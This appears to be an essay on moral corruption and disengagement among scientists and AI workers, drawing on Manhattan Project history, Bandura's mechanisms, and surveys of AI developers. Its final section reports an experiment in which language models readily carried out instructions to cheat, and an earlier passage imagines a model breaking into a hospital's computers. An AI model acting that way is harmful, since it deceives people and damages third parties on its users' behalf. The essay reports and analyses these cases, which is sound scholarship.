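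Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, thought that people could do great evil without wicked motives. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. He talked in stock phrases and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view, but he struck her as neither a monster nor stupid. She called this inability thoughtlessness. She later described thinking as a conversation with oneself that makes it hard to do things one couldn't live with. The historian Bettina Stangneth has since used interviews that Eichmann gave in Argentina to argue that he was a committed Nazi who played the dull official in court. Arendt was probably wrong about Eichmann, but other people may still fit her description.

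Some scientists may have been thoughtless in this way. After the war the Allies held ten German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. Weiss's *Scientific blinders* describes the evening they heard about Hiroshima, when Walther Gerlach asked, "What were we working for?" Otto Hahn answered with a list of technical aims, such as building an engine and calculating the weight of atoms. Weiss infers that the physicists had hardly discussed the morality of their work in the five years they spent on it. She may well be right, but Hahn had little to do with the German nuclear project, and prisoners had good reason to describe their work as pure science, even to one another.

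People like Hubinger think about the danger constantly, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's account of moral corruption fits them better than thoughtlessness does. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), a paper on climate change, he argued that people now alive get the benefits of burning fuel while later generations, who can't object, bear most of the harm. People in that position want arguments for carrying on, and they can find plenty because the subject is complicated. He thought they were prone to selective attention, unreasonable doubt, complacency and similar faults.

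In a 2011 book with the same main title, Gardiner illustrated this with Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood promises his dying father to look after his stepmother and half-sisters, and decides to give the sisters £1,000 each. His wife thinks £500 would be generous. They then consider an annuity for the mother, and then an occasional present of £50. By the end of the conversation, he is convinced that his father only meant him to help them move house and send them some fish and game. He has a reason for each step and never decides to break his promise.

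A convenient argument may also be sound. The replaceability argument is convenient for Petra, but refuting it requires showing that equally good replacements are scarce, not that she profits from it. Her critics have convenient arguments too. A philosopher whom no AI company would hire gives up nothing by concluding that nobody should work for one. Convenience is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but people usually check convenient arguments less carefully.

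### How corruption differs from guilt and moral injury

Walzer considers his politician guilty of a wrong, but if the politician still sees torture as he did before, the act has not corrupted him. An inspector who takes a bribe to pass a faulty bridge has abused his office, which is what people usually mean by corruption in politics. But he may see the faults and know that he is doing wrong, and his moral judgment may be as good as it was before.

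Moral injury is close to the opposite of moral corruption. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay made the idea widely known through his work with Vietnam veterans, and in 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues described it as the lasting harm that can follow when people do, fail to prevent or witness things that violate their deepest moral beliefs. It hurts because they still hold those beliefs. After the bomb was built, the electronics specialist Willie Higinbotham wrote to his mother from Los Alamos that he was "not a bit proud of the job we have done" (Los Alamos Study Group, *Historical Objections from Scientists Working on the First Bomb*). The letter suggests that his standards had survived, though it isn't enough to show moral injury. Moral injury might later lead to corruption, because one way to end the pain is to stop believing that one did anything wrong.

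It is harder to tell corruption from an honest change of mind. Suppose Callum joined his company thinking its models had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three years later he puts the chance at 2%. One can ask whether the Callum who joined would have endorsed this change if someone had described to him how it would happen, and whether it came from evidence or self-interest. If he said at the start which tests would reassure him, and the models passed them, he has probably learned something. If little has changed except that his shares are worth two million dollars and all his friends work in the same building, he should be suspicious of the change.

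Looking ahead in this way catches gradual changes that people miss at the time. Once Dashwood has settled on £500, he can accept the argument for an annuity, but at his father's bedside he would have been appalled by the fish. So the test has to compare people with who they were at the start, not a month ago. Even then, failing this part of the test proves little, because some people improve in ways that their earlier selves would have hated, such as a slave owner's son who becomes an abolitionist.

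Evidence often supports the conclusion that also serves a person's interests, so Callum can also ask how he would have reacted if the tests had gone badly. If he would have blamed the tests, the good results didn't really persuade him. The answers to both questions show whether he formed his new opinion in a way that anyone should trust, but it takes a moral argument to show that the change was for the worse.

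### Do people have a character to corrupt?

Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew on experiments in social psychology when they doubted that character explains much of what people do. In one of these, from 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 trainee ministers across Princeton to give a short talk. Each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of those with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan made no clear difference. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of schoolchildren and found that a child's honesty in one setting, such as marking his own test, only weakly predicted whether he would cheat in another.

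Harman concluded that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepted that people have narrow and fairly stable dispositions, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends, but thought broad traits like courage are rare. If they are right, Petra's job may change what she does without changing who she is, and her behavior would return to normal when she left.

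Defenders of character reply that how a person behaves in a doorway one afternoon is weak evidence of their character, much as one exam answer is weak evidence of a student's ability. Psychologists predict behaviour much better when they average it over many occasions. Rachana Kamtekar added that Aristotle meant by character the whole way a person reasons about what to do, not just a tendency to help or be honest. Aristotle also thought full virtue was rare, so he would not have been surprised that most people lack it.

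Corruption doesn't require broad traits. Doris's narrow ones are enough, because a lasting habit of ignoring bad test results at work is dangerous even in someone who is an excellent father. Most of the public's concern would be justified even if the change were temporary. If Denise judges badly only while she holds her post, those are still the years when her judgment matters to other people. The situationists, as philosophers call Harman and Doris, do offer a useful check, which is to see whether the change lasts after the person leaves the job.

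### Why Rotblat left Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, is a good place to look for corruption because many of its scientists joined mainly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and that reason later ceased to apply. By the end of 1944 it was clear to some of them that Germany would not build one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

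Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who went to Liverpool in 1939, found the idea of using his knowledge to make a nuclear weapon "abhorrent", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. In the museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said he spent months working out a rationale for building one anyway, which was that Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if the Allies had one too. He took his doubts to his old professor in Poland, who told him to follow his own conscience but said he would not do the work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat overcame his scruples.

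Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Allies designed the bomb, in January 1944. He saw how enormous the American effort was and doubted that Germany could match it during a war. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Hitler. Talking to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made Rotblat worry about an arms race after the war. In October, James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave.

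Security officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that he showed they had invented much of it, but they still made him promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. He said he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's reasoning passes the test well. He took the job for one reason, which he could state in advance, and he left when the evidence showed that it no longer held, at some personal sacrifice. But most of this comes from his own memory. He first told the story publicly some forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). His biographer Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than that "moralistic account", though "no less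 noble". For instance, Chadwick saw clear advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back at Liverpool. The abstract of *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers contradict parts of his story.

Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* simplifies the story further, saying he left in disgust at what Groves said. But he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the news about Germany made him decide to leave, and he said much the same in 1989. People admire him for his honesty, yet he left a muddled record of his reasons, so we shouldn't put much weight on an engineer's account of why she stayed.

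Rotblat also reported that colleagues with a social conscience mostly told him they were curious to see whether the theory worked, and wanted to leave any debate until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use the work. He is not a neutral judge of the people who stayed, but he didn't claim to be better than them, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if it happened again. In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper quotes him calling the work "an addiction", in which people justify a thing only after they have made it.

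### Wilson, Oppenheimer and Szilard

Robert Wilson, who ran the cyclotron group at Los Alamos, had been a pacifist before the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, from 1982, he described calling a meeting in early 1945 to ask why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble, then came and dominated it. Oppenheimer argued that the countries about to found the United Nations should know such a weapon was possible, because otherwise the military might keep it secret and the peace would be made in ignorance of it. About twenty people attended and generally agreed to carry on, a conclusion Wilson later called a rationalisation.

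That account is hard to reconcile with what he had written in 1970. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, quotes him wondering why Germany's defeat had not made him re-examine his part in the work. "The thought never occurred", he wrote, and as far as he knew, none of his friends had raised the question either. He regretted not leaving. He may have forgotten the meeting, or both accounts may be true. If the group settled the matter in the winter, he may have felt no need to reopen it when Germany surrendered in May. Oppenheimer's argument would then have both persuaded him and kept him from reconsidering when the facts changed.

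The argument may even have been good, but it justified showing the world a bomb, which Wilson wanted to do somewhere uninhabited. In June, Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists advised the government that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (reprinted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). Hiroshima left Wilson deeply depressed. After the war he refused all secret work, so whatever had happened to his judgment in 1945 did not last.

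In *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, Oppenheimer (1945) listed the reasons people had given for building the bomb. The first was fear of the enemy, which he admitted "wore off a little" as victory became certain. Others were curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the belief that the world should know what was possible. He said he had probably given all these reasons himself at one time or another. But he thought the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity", because "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." Rotblat, however, had stopped working on the bomb eleven months before the speech. Oppenheimer also warned that what people say about their motives is never quite adequate, and this applies to his own explanation too.

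His later record is more troubling. In 1949 he chaired an official committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and its majority wrote that such a weapon "should never be produced". By 1951 there was a much better design, and his opposition faded. At his 1954 security hearing he explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. But a design that makes the bomb more likely to work only strengthens the objection that nobody should build it. He seems to have changed his mind because the problem appealed to him as a scientist, though he also had one respectable reason to reconsider, since Soviet physicists might find the same design.

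Wilson had admired Oppenheimer's campaign for international control of atomic energy just after the war, and was dismayed to see him drift towards a military answer to the Soviet Union. They quarrelled for years, partly because Oppenheimer disapproved of Wilson's refusal to do secret work. After the hearing stripped Oppenheimer of his influence, Wilson thought Oppenheimer became more like his old self. He attributed the difference to the pressures of high responsibility. Wilson's account supports Harman and Doris, since the change seems to have ended with the job, though Wilson was a friend and may have seen what he hoped to see.

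Oppenheimer also expressed remorse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* quotes him as saying that physicists had "known sin", and Time's *Expiation* quotes him on the scientists' "troubled sense of responsibility". His remorse evidently didn't stop him from dropping his objection to the next weapon.

Leo Szilard had helped start the American project because he feared a German bomb. He did not leave either, but he spent the spring and summer of 1945 trying to stop his own side from using the bomb. He signed the Franck Report, in which seven Chicago scientists argued for a demonstration before any attack on a Japanese city. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the report reached the government's advisory committee in June, and the committee rejected the idea. In July, Szilard (1945) noted in *A Petition to the President of the United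 States*, addressed to President Truman, that Germany's defeat had ended the danger of a German atomic attack.

Szilard stayed in the project, but it is hard to find any sign of moral corruption in him. Though he expected his petition to fail, he asked colleagues to put their moral opposition on record however small the chance of success, because many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against what Germany did (Szilard 1945, *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). The petition got 70 signatures (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*). According to an editor's note in that source, officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", probably to retaliate. Truman never saw the petition. In 1963 Szilard still thought that using the bomb had been wrong (Papers Past, *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*).

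Szilard asked Edward Teller, later the best-known champion of the hydrogen bomb, to sign his petition. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, refused, writing that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" and that no amount of protest would save their souls. He saw the moral issue as clearly as Szilard did and decided to do nothing about it. He said he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. That interest was there from the start, so it looks like a standing motive and not a change in him.

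### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. According to JF Ptak Science Books, about 150 of some 250 replied. Each read five options and put a number in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these totals:

| Option, in brief | Votes | Share |
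|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
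| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

A defender of the bombing could add the top three rows and say that 87% accepted full use in the end, while an opponent could say that 85% did not choose the most militarily effective use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean exploding a bomb over an empty bay or dropping one on a naval base with a town around it, and Truman soon described Hiroshima as a military base.

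The poll counts against the idea that weapons work destroys moral judgment. Most of those who voted had been helping to make a bomb and still wanted to give the enemy a chance to surrender before using it fully. But nobody had asked them the same questions when they joined, so we can't tell from the poll whether they had changed. Daniels also didn't ask whether they should stop work. And Chicago had finished most of its part by then, so people there had more time to think than those at Los Alamos.

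### Three studies of nuclear professionals

Later researchers studied people who had made a career of nuclear weapons. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), Carol Cohn described a year she spent among American nuclear strategists, who talked of "clean bombs" and "collateral damage". Cohn opposed nuclear weapons, but she was surprised to enjoy speaking the language, and it made her less afraid. As she became more fluent, she found it harder to say what she believed, because the language had no word for peace. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which describes a balance between arsenals. She began to think more about which weapons would survive an attack and less about which people would.

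Cohn's report is the best evidence in the three studies that perception can change, because she observed the change in herself over a few months. But she recovered well enough to write the paper, so the change didn't last and doesn't meet the definition of corruption. She may have noticed it only because she arrived as a critic. A young strategist who learned the language with no settled opinions would have had no earlier views to compare with the new ones.

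The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and found that many had shut down emotionally to cope. He called this reduced capacity to feel "psychic numbing". In *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), he and Eric Markusen argued that people who design nuclear weapons and plan their use go numb in a similar way, which lets decent men prepare for mass killing. They compared these professionals with the doctors and officials who served the Nazis, but accepted that preparing a deterrent is very different from carrying out a genocide.

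Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former anti-nuclear campaigner, did fieldwork at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California in the late 1980s. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he described weapons designers of varied politics, many of them churchgoers, who had thought about the ethics of their work. They believed that they made nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them. Some considered this more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies do fire at people. Gusterson doubted that the designers were in denial and attributed their calm to their belief that deterrence worked.

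Lifton and Markusen would presumably call such calm a symptom of numbing. But that reply makes the diagnosis impossible to refute, because it treats designers' distress as a sign of feelings of guilt and their calm as a sign of numbing. Calm isn't necessarily a sign of worrying numbness, as with a surgeon who doesn't cry over a patient.

But people can reflect a good deal and still reason badly, as Gardiner would point out. An ethic of deterrence is convenient for someone who designs bombs, and he learns it from colleagues who have the same interest in believing it. The Cold War ended without a nuclear attack, which fits the designers' view but also fits the view that everyone was lucky. The laboratory kept working on weapons after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Other countries still had nuclear weapons, so its staff may have had good reasons to continue, but Rotblat's question about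 Germany's defeat applies to them too.

### Did the work change them, or did it select them?

None of these studies can show whether the work changed people or simply attracted and kept a certain kind of person. Suppose a laboratory hires 100 physicists, of whom 50 are comfortable with weapons work and 50 have doubts. Over ten years nobody changes their mind, but 40 of the doubters and 10 of the others leave. An anthropologist who arrives then will find that 40 of the remaining 50 are comfortable with the work, and she might conclude that the laboratory had persuaded most of its doubters.

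Selection starts before anyone is hired, so a study of only the scientists at Los Alamos would miss people who turned the work down. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, refused to join the Manhattan Project and said, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Isidor Rabi declined the post of associate director at Los Alamos, mainly because he thought radar would matter more to the war. Lamperti also reports that Rabi had hated bombing since seeing pictures of a Japanese raid near Shanghai.

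To do better, a researcher would have to interview people when they received a job offer, then follow them for years, including those who turned it down and those who took it and later left. If those who joined became more comfortable with weapons than applicants who narrowly missed getting the job, the work had probably changed them. The researcher would still have to find out whether they had learned something or had merely got used to the work. Cohn, Lifton and Markusen, and Gusterson all studied people who were already doing the work, and secrecy would have made a more ambitious study very difficult.

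### Michael Nielsen's comparison with AI workers

In August 2023 the scientist Michael Nielsen spoke before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer* to an audience that included many people who worked on AI. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) described meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Nielsen asked why they worked there, and they replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". He had often met people who feared AI and worked on it anyway, and he found many of their justifications self-serving or self-deceiving. He compared these people with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, but said he had not decided what people should do.

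The anecdote about the house and the car is horrifying, but it isn't evidence of corruption, because the speaker may already have cared mostly about houses and cars at the age of twenty. The speaker was at least candid, and Gardiner would probably worry more about someone with a sophisticated reason for staying. Nielsen also observed that most of the arguments people now use to defend the Manhattan Project, such as the lives saved by ending the war, played little part in the scientists' early thinking. Reasons like these, which appear after the decision, are closer to what a test for corruption should look for.

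*Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer* reproduces his brief sketches of several physicists, including Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who gave the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thought they were sincerely trying to do right, and their case shows that someone can be morally serious and still make a terrible mistake. He said that Rotblat's departure from the bomb project seemed to make no difference at the time, but began a train of thought that led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Nielsen concluded from Rotblat's example that it is a mistake to join a project merely because one can't stop it alone.

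Rotblat's example doesn't quite show that, because his resignation itself can have influenced hardly anyone during the war. He had promised to hide his reasons, and Wilson, whose group he had worked in, didn't know that anyone had left on principle. Rotblat's decades of campaigning mattered far more, and some physicists who had stayed at Los Alamos until the end campaigned as well. Coxon could explain himself to millions of people within days of resigning, which makes leaving an AI company a much more effective protest than leaving Los Alamos was.

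The physicists at Los Alamos worked for an elected government in a war against Hitler, and they had no financial stake in the bomb. People at frontier AI companies don't have that excuse, and many of them stand to get rich. But the comparison is unfair to them in another respect, because a bomb is made to kill people or threaten to, while most of what AI companies sell is useful and harmless. Someone who develops a model that finds cancers can enjoy her work without becoming numb.

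The physicists also had a clear occasion to reconsider when Germany surrendered, because the reason many of them had given for joining was plainly gone. Even then, Wilson couldn't remember asking himself whether to go on. A researcher who joined an AI company because a careless rival might develop the technology first may never have such an occasion, since a new rival can appear whenever an old one falls behind. She would have to decide in advance what would end her reason for being there, and write it down before she owned shares that gave her a financial reason to stay.

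## How people excuse harmful work: moral disengagement

A researcher who writes down which events would end her reason for building AI can still talk herself out of leaving when one happens. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people excuse acting against their own principles, a process he called moral disengagement. Unlike moral corruption, it doesn't require a person's standards to change.

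In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) explains that children learn standards of right and wrong from other people and gradually adopt them as their own. As adults, they compare their actions with those standards, and they mostly behave well because they expect to think badly of themselves if they fall short. But this restraint works only when something triggers it. A person can avoid self-reproach by describing an act differently, playing down his part in it, ignoring its effects, or thinking less of its victims. He may therefore behave very differently at home and at the office without changing his standards.

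### The eight mechanisms

In moral justification, people persuade themselves that a harmful act serves a worthy purpose. Bandura thought armies turn recruits into fighters without changing their personalities, by convincing them that killing in this war is right. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed computer science students about the companies they were applying to, and one student wrote, "Spying on others is a patriotic duty." A founder's claim that humanity needs his company at the front of AI development has the same form, though it may be true.

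Euphemistic labelling gives a harmful act a nicer name. Bandura found that the nuclear power industry called an explosion an "energetic disassembly" and a reactor accident a "normal aberration". He also included sentences that hide who acted, and quoted a driver who told police that a telephone pole "was approaching" before it hit his car. An AI team might similarly describe a model's break-in to a hospital's computers as "unplanned tool use", and write that a safeguard "was not enabled" without mentioning who left it off.

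People also excuse an act by comparing it with something worse, which Bandura called advantageous comparison. Those who use it to defend violence usually predict that nothing gentler would work and that the harm they do will prevent more suffering than it causes. Bandura warned that both predictions are easy to get wrong, and that people who already favour violence tend to exaggerate the threat. One student in the survey combined a comparison with the replaceability excuse, judging an imagined worker only by nationality and writing that the company would otherwise hire an Indian worker for pennies and "put out infinitely worse stuff".

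People displace responsibility when they treat whoever ordered an act as the one responsible for it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, the experimenter said that he took responsibility for the electric shocks that volunteers believed they were giving. Bandura noted that superiors are rarely so open in real life, and that they hint and avoid questions that might turn up something incriminating. In an invented example, Denise's superiors never ask whether she has seen the raw logs, and she tells herself that they would have asked if it mattered. People who displace responsibility may still be conscientious. Bandura thought that the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the harm their own actions cause.

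Bandura also included diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible because they are one of many. He thought that division of labour encourages this because people start to focus on doing their own small job efficiently. In a 1975 experiment, he and two colleagues let volunteers give others what they thought were electric shocks as punishment for poor problem-solving. The volunteers chose harsher shocks when a group shared the decision than when they decided alone. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed a man they call Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service. He said that people were building "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody was fully accountable for the whole process.

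People distort consequences when they ignore, minimise or disbelieve the harm they do, and distance makes this easier. About 65% of Milgram's volunteers gave the strongest shock when the victim was in another room, but only 30% did when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Bandura thought that disengagement came easiest to people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decisions nor see the results. A student who was relaxed about companies collecting data on millions of people asked, "what's the worst they could do to me?", without considering the possible harm to everyone else.

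Dehumanisation means seeing victims as less than human, as when Greek torturers called their prisoners "worms". In the 1975 experiment, volunteers were harsher to people the researchers had likened to animals. Few people who build AI talk about anyone this way, and if the danger is extinction, the possible victims include their own children. They are more likely to talk about the harm in abstract terms. In an invented meeting, Petra's colleagues discuss "tail outcomes" for an hour without anyone mentioning that people die in these outcomes.

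The last mechanism is attribution of blame, in which people blame the victims or claim that circumstances forced them to act. Some of the students who worried about companies that damage people's mental health held the users responsible. One wrote, "People need more self control." A chief executive (also invented) who says his rivals left him no choice is blaming circumstances.

Several mechanisms often work together. Bandura describes a prison guard who helped with 126 executions by gas. The guard only strapped the prisoners' legs to the chair, so he could say that he wasn't the executioner, and he called the extra $35 he got each time a lot of money for "baby-sitting". He used to think about the executions when he got home, but eventually, he said, "it was just another job". If his feelings never came back, the change was lasting and so counts as moral corruption. Playing down a harm once,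 as a student might in a survey answer, doesn't necessarily show such a change.

### True justifications and excuses

Researchers usually measure moral disengagement by asking people whether they agree with statements that excuse harm. Bandura and three colleagues published such a scale for children and adolescents in 1996. One of its statements is "It is alright to fight to protect your friends," and another concerns lying to keep friends out of trouble. Children who agree with more of the statements score higher and tend to behave more aggressively, but the scale may be measuring something other than the switching off of moral standards.

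Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, object that people may accept such statements for good moral reasons. Moral principles sometimes conflict, and a person who breaks one to keep another, such as by lying to save a life, hasn't stopped caring about the first. In one study, Bandura and two colleagues counted it as disengagement to say that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. By that standard, anyone who approves of the D-Day landings seems to be disengaged. People also weigh principles against each other in imaginary cases, such as whether to kill one person to save five, where they have no misdeeds of their own to excuse.

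A researcher has to judge that an act was wrong before she can call something an excuse for it, and she can't derive that judgment from psychology. When a German minister was pleased that the country's birth rate had risen, Bandura accused her of giving legitimacy to harmful practices. Readers who don't think a higher German birth rate is harmful won't think she had anything to excuse.

In a reply printed after Dahl and Waltzer's review, Bandura complained that psychologists who study moral reasoning neglect moral conduct. He said they had rarely measured whether people who reason well also behave well, and that people can use good standards for harmful ends. He was right that reasoning isn't enough, but that doesn't help anyone interpret a questionnaire answer without other evidence.

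A version of the scale for AI workers could include the statement "It is acceptable to train a dangerous model if a less careful company would otherwise train it." Carlsmith, who set out the case against joining Anthropic at length before he joined, might well agree with it. An engineer who picked up the idea in his first week and hasn't thought about the danger since might agree too, and the scale would give them both the same score.

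The two men differ in how the belief affects them. Disengagement is supposed to remove self-reproach, but Walzer's politician justifies ordering torture and still feels guilty, so he isn't disengaged. A true justification can also serve as an excuse. Suppose Petra is right that a rival would do worse, but she thinks of this only when a friend asks about the risk, and it has never made her own work more careful. She is using a true belief to avoid thinking about what she does. A researcher would need long interviews, or years of watching her work, to discover that. Calm public statements wouldn't be enough, because people hide their doubts when defending themselves. Dahl and Waltzer make this point about the tobacco executives whom Bandura quotes.

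### Passing responsibility along

People who build software often say that its ethical problems are somebody else's responsibility. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Engineers build AI products out of modules that other people wrote, and may never learn where their own modules end up. Many interviewees thought that people earlier or later in the chain should deal with questions about harm. Abdalla and colleagues call this ethical distancing. They add that engineers who did spot a problem close to their own work often lacked the power to fix it. It would be unfair to class this lack of power with the excuses.

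An older study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), found much the same gap between principle and practice in interviews with six people at five companies that developed AI. All six agreed that it was useful for their organisation to consider ethics, but said that their development practices didn't do so. One, who led development at a small healthcare company, explained that strict regulations had already settled most ethical questions, so the team thought about them "even less". It is fairly sensible to leave such questions to a competent regulator, but it would be dangerous to leave them to Denise, who depends on the companies to tell her what to worry about.

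Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviewees most often held the data responsible for harms such as bias. Edward said AI was only a collection of methods, which the Chinese government could use to track dissidents and others could use to monitor whales. Manish, a developer, disagreed and said people in his field couldn't "blindly close our eyes" to bad data. Divya first said no specific group was responsible for bias, and then that only developers knew enough to remove it. Her answers are hard to reconcile, because people who alone can prevent a harm usually bear considerable responsibility for it.

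Another participant, Paul, had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation. He said the members gave up without agreeing on any standard, and were frustrated that they couldn't somehow make the AI a moral agent, since it would have suited them all to blame it.

Interviews can also show that developers take these questions seriously. Tricia Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie interviewed 40 developers for *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2025). They found people who knew about the moral dilemmas in their work but had little guidance or training, and their industry's focus on innovation and profit left little room for reflection. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a philosophical article based on existing studies, argues that companies depend on developers to build AI but don't treat them as people with moral judgment of their own, and that this is unjustifiable.

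The article also considers the excuses that go with "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding anyone to hold responsible when many people contributed to a result. It concludes from the earlier studies that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack a strong professional community that could scrutinize their choices. That may well be a fair excuse for a lone data scientist at an insurance firm, but it is a poor one for Petra, who works down the corridor from Callum and could ask him what he thinks.

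### Students looking for work

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, listed the companies they had applied to, and said how much they would mind if their work served the military, invaded people's privacy, or contributed to one of three other harms. If a respondent objected to something that one of those companies was known for, the survey pointed this out and asked for an explanation. Of the six job considerations listed, pay ranked highest on average (2.31) and ethical concerns ranked lowest (5.01).

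Two researchers sorted the surveyed students' written explanations into categories and classed those of 18% of respondents as "moral disengagement", the most common category. The students didn't take a test of moral disengagement, so the figure doesn't mean that 18% of computer science students are morally disengaged. It also depends on the researchers' own moral views. A student who says that collecting personal data does little harm may be minimising the harm, or may have thought it through and reached a conclusion that the researchers reject.

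Many students said that they needed a job, and one said they would take an internship from Satan to avoid becoming homeless. Poverty of that kind reduces blame, which a euphemism doesn't do, but Petra can't claim it. Canadians were more likely to write about desperation, and Americans about pay and their careers.

The students had more conscience than the rankings suggest. Of those who had some concern about a practice and had applied to a company involved in it, 55% said being reminded of the company's involvement made them less likely to apply there. They also thought other people cared less than they did. Among those who were in their final year or had just graduated, 30% were concerned about their work serving the military, but they guessed that only 17% of people in the field would be. On privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, and they expected 1% of the field to share that concern. Someone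 who thinks nobody else minds has less reason to speak up, and their silence then leads others to think they don't mind either. One student who helped with the research asked not to be named in the paper for fear of hurting their career.

None of these interviews and surveys can show that building AI makes people morally worse. Most of the students hadn't started their careers, and nobody studied them again after they started work. People may give reasons they thought of after deciding, or reasons that sound good to a stranger. The students who replied may care more about ethics than those who ignored the email. No one asked law students or nurses the same questions, so we don't know whether people in computing make more excuses than anyone else. A study of six people at five companies can show that an attitude exists, but not how common it is. None of the studies concentrated on frontier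 AI companies, where people know more about the danger and stand to make far more money.

### Letting a machine do it

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can watch what people do when money is at stake. Nils Köbis and colleagues did this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2025. Participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them. The share who stayed honest depended heavily on how they gave the machine its instructions:

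| How participants reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | about half |
| By setting the machine a goal, from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

Participants who set a dial towards profit can have the machine cheat without ever describing the lie, even privately, whereas those who write a rule for turning a two into a six have to spell it out. The superiors Bandura describes protect themselves in much the same way, by hinting at what they want and avoiding learning how their subordinates achieve it. Some participants may also have thought a halfway setting was a fair compromise and not a request to cheat, so the lowest figure probably includes some confusion as well as dishonesty.

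In other experiments in the same paper, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language to a person or a large language model. They didn't consistently ask for more cheating from machines than from people, but the machines were far more likely to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models tested are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. A boss whose subordinate refuses has to face what he asked for, and he loses that check when he gives the task to a machine that complies.

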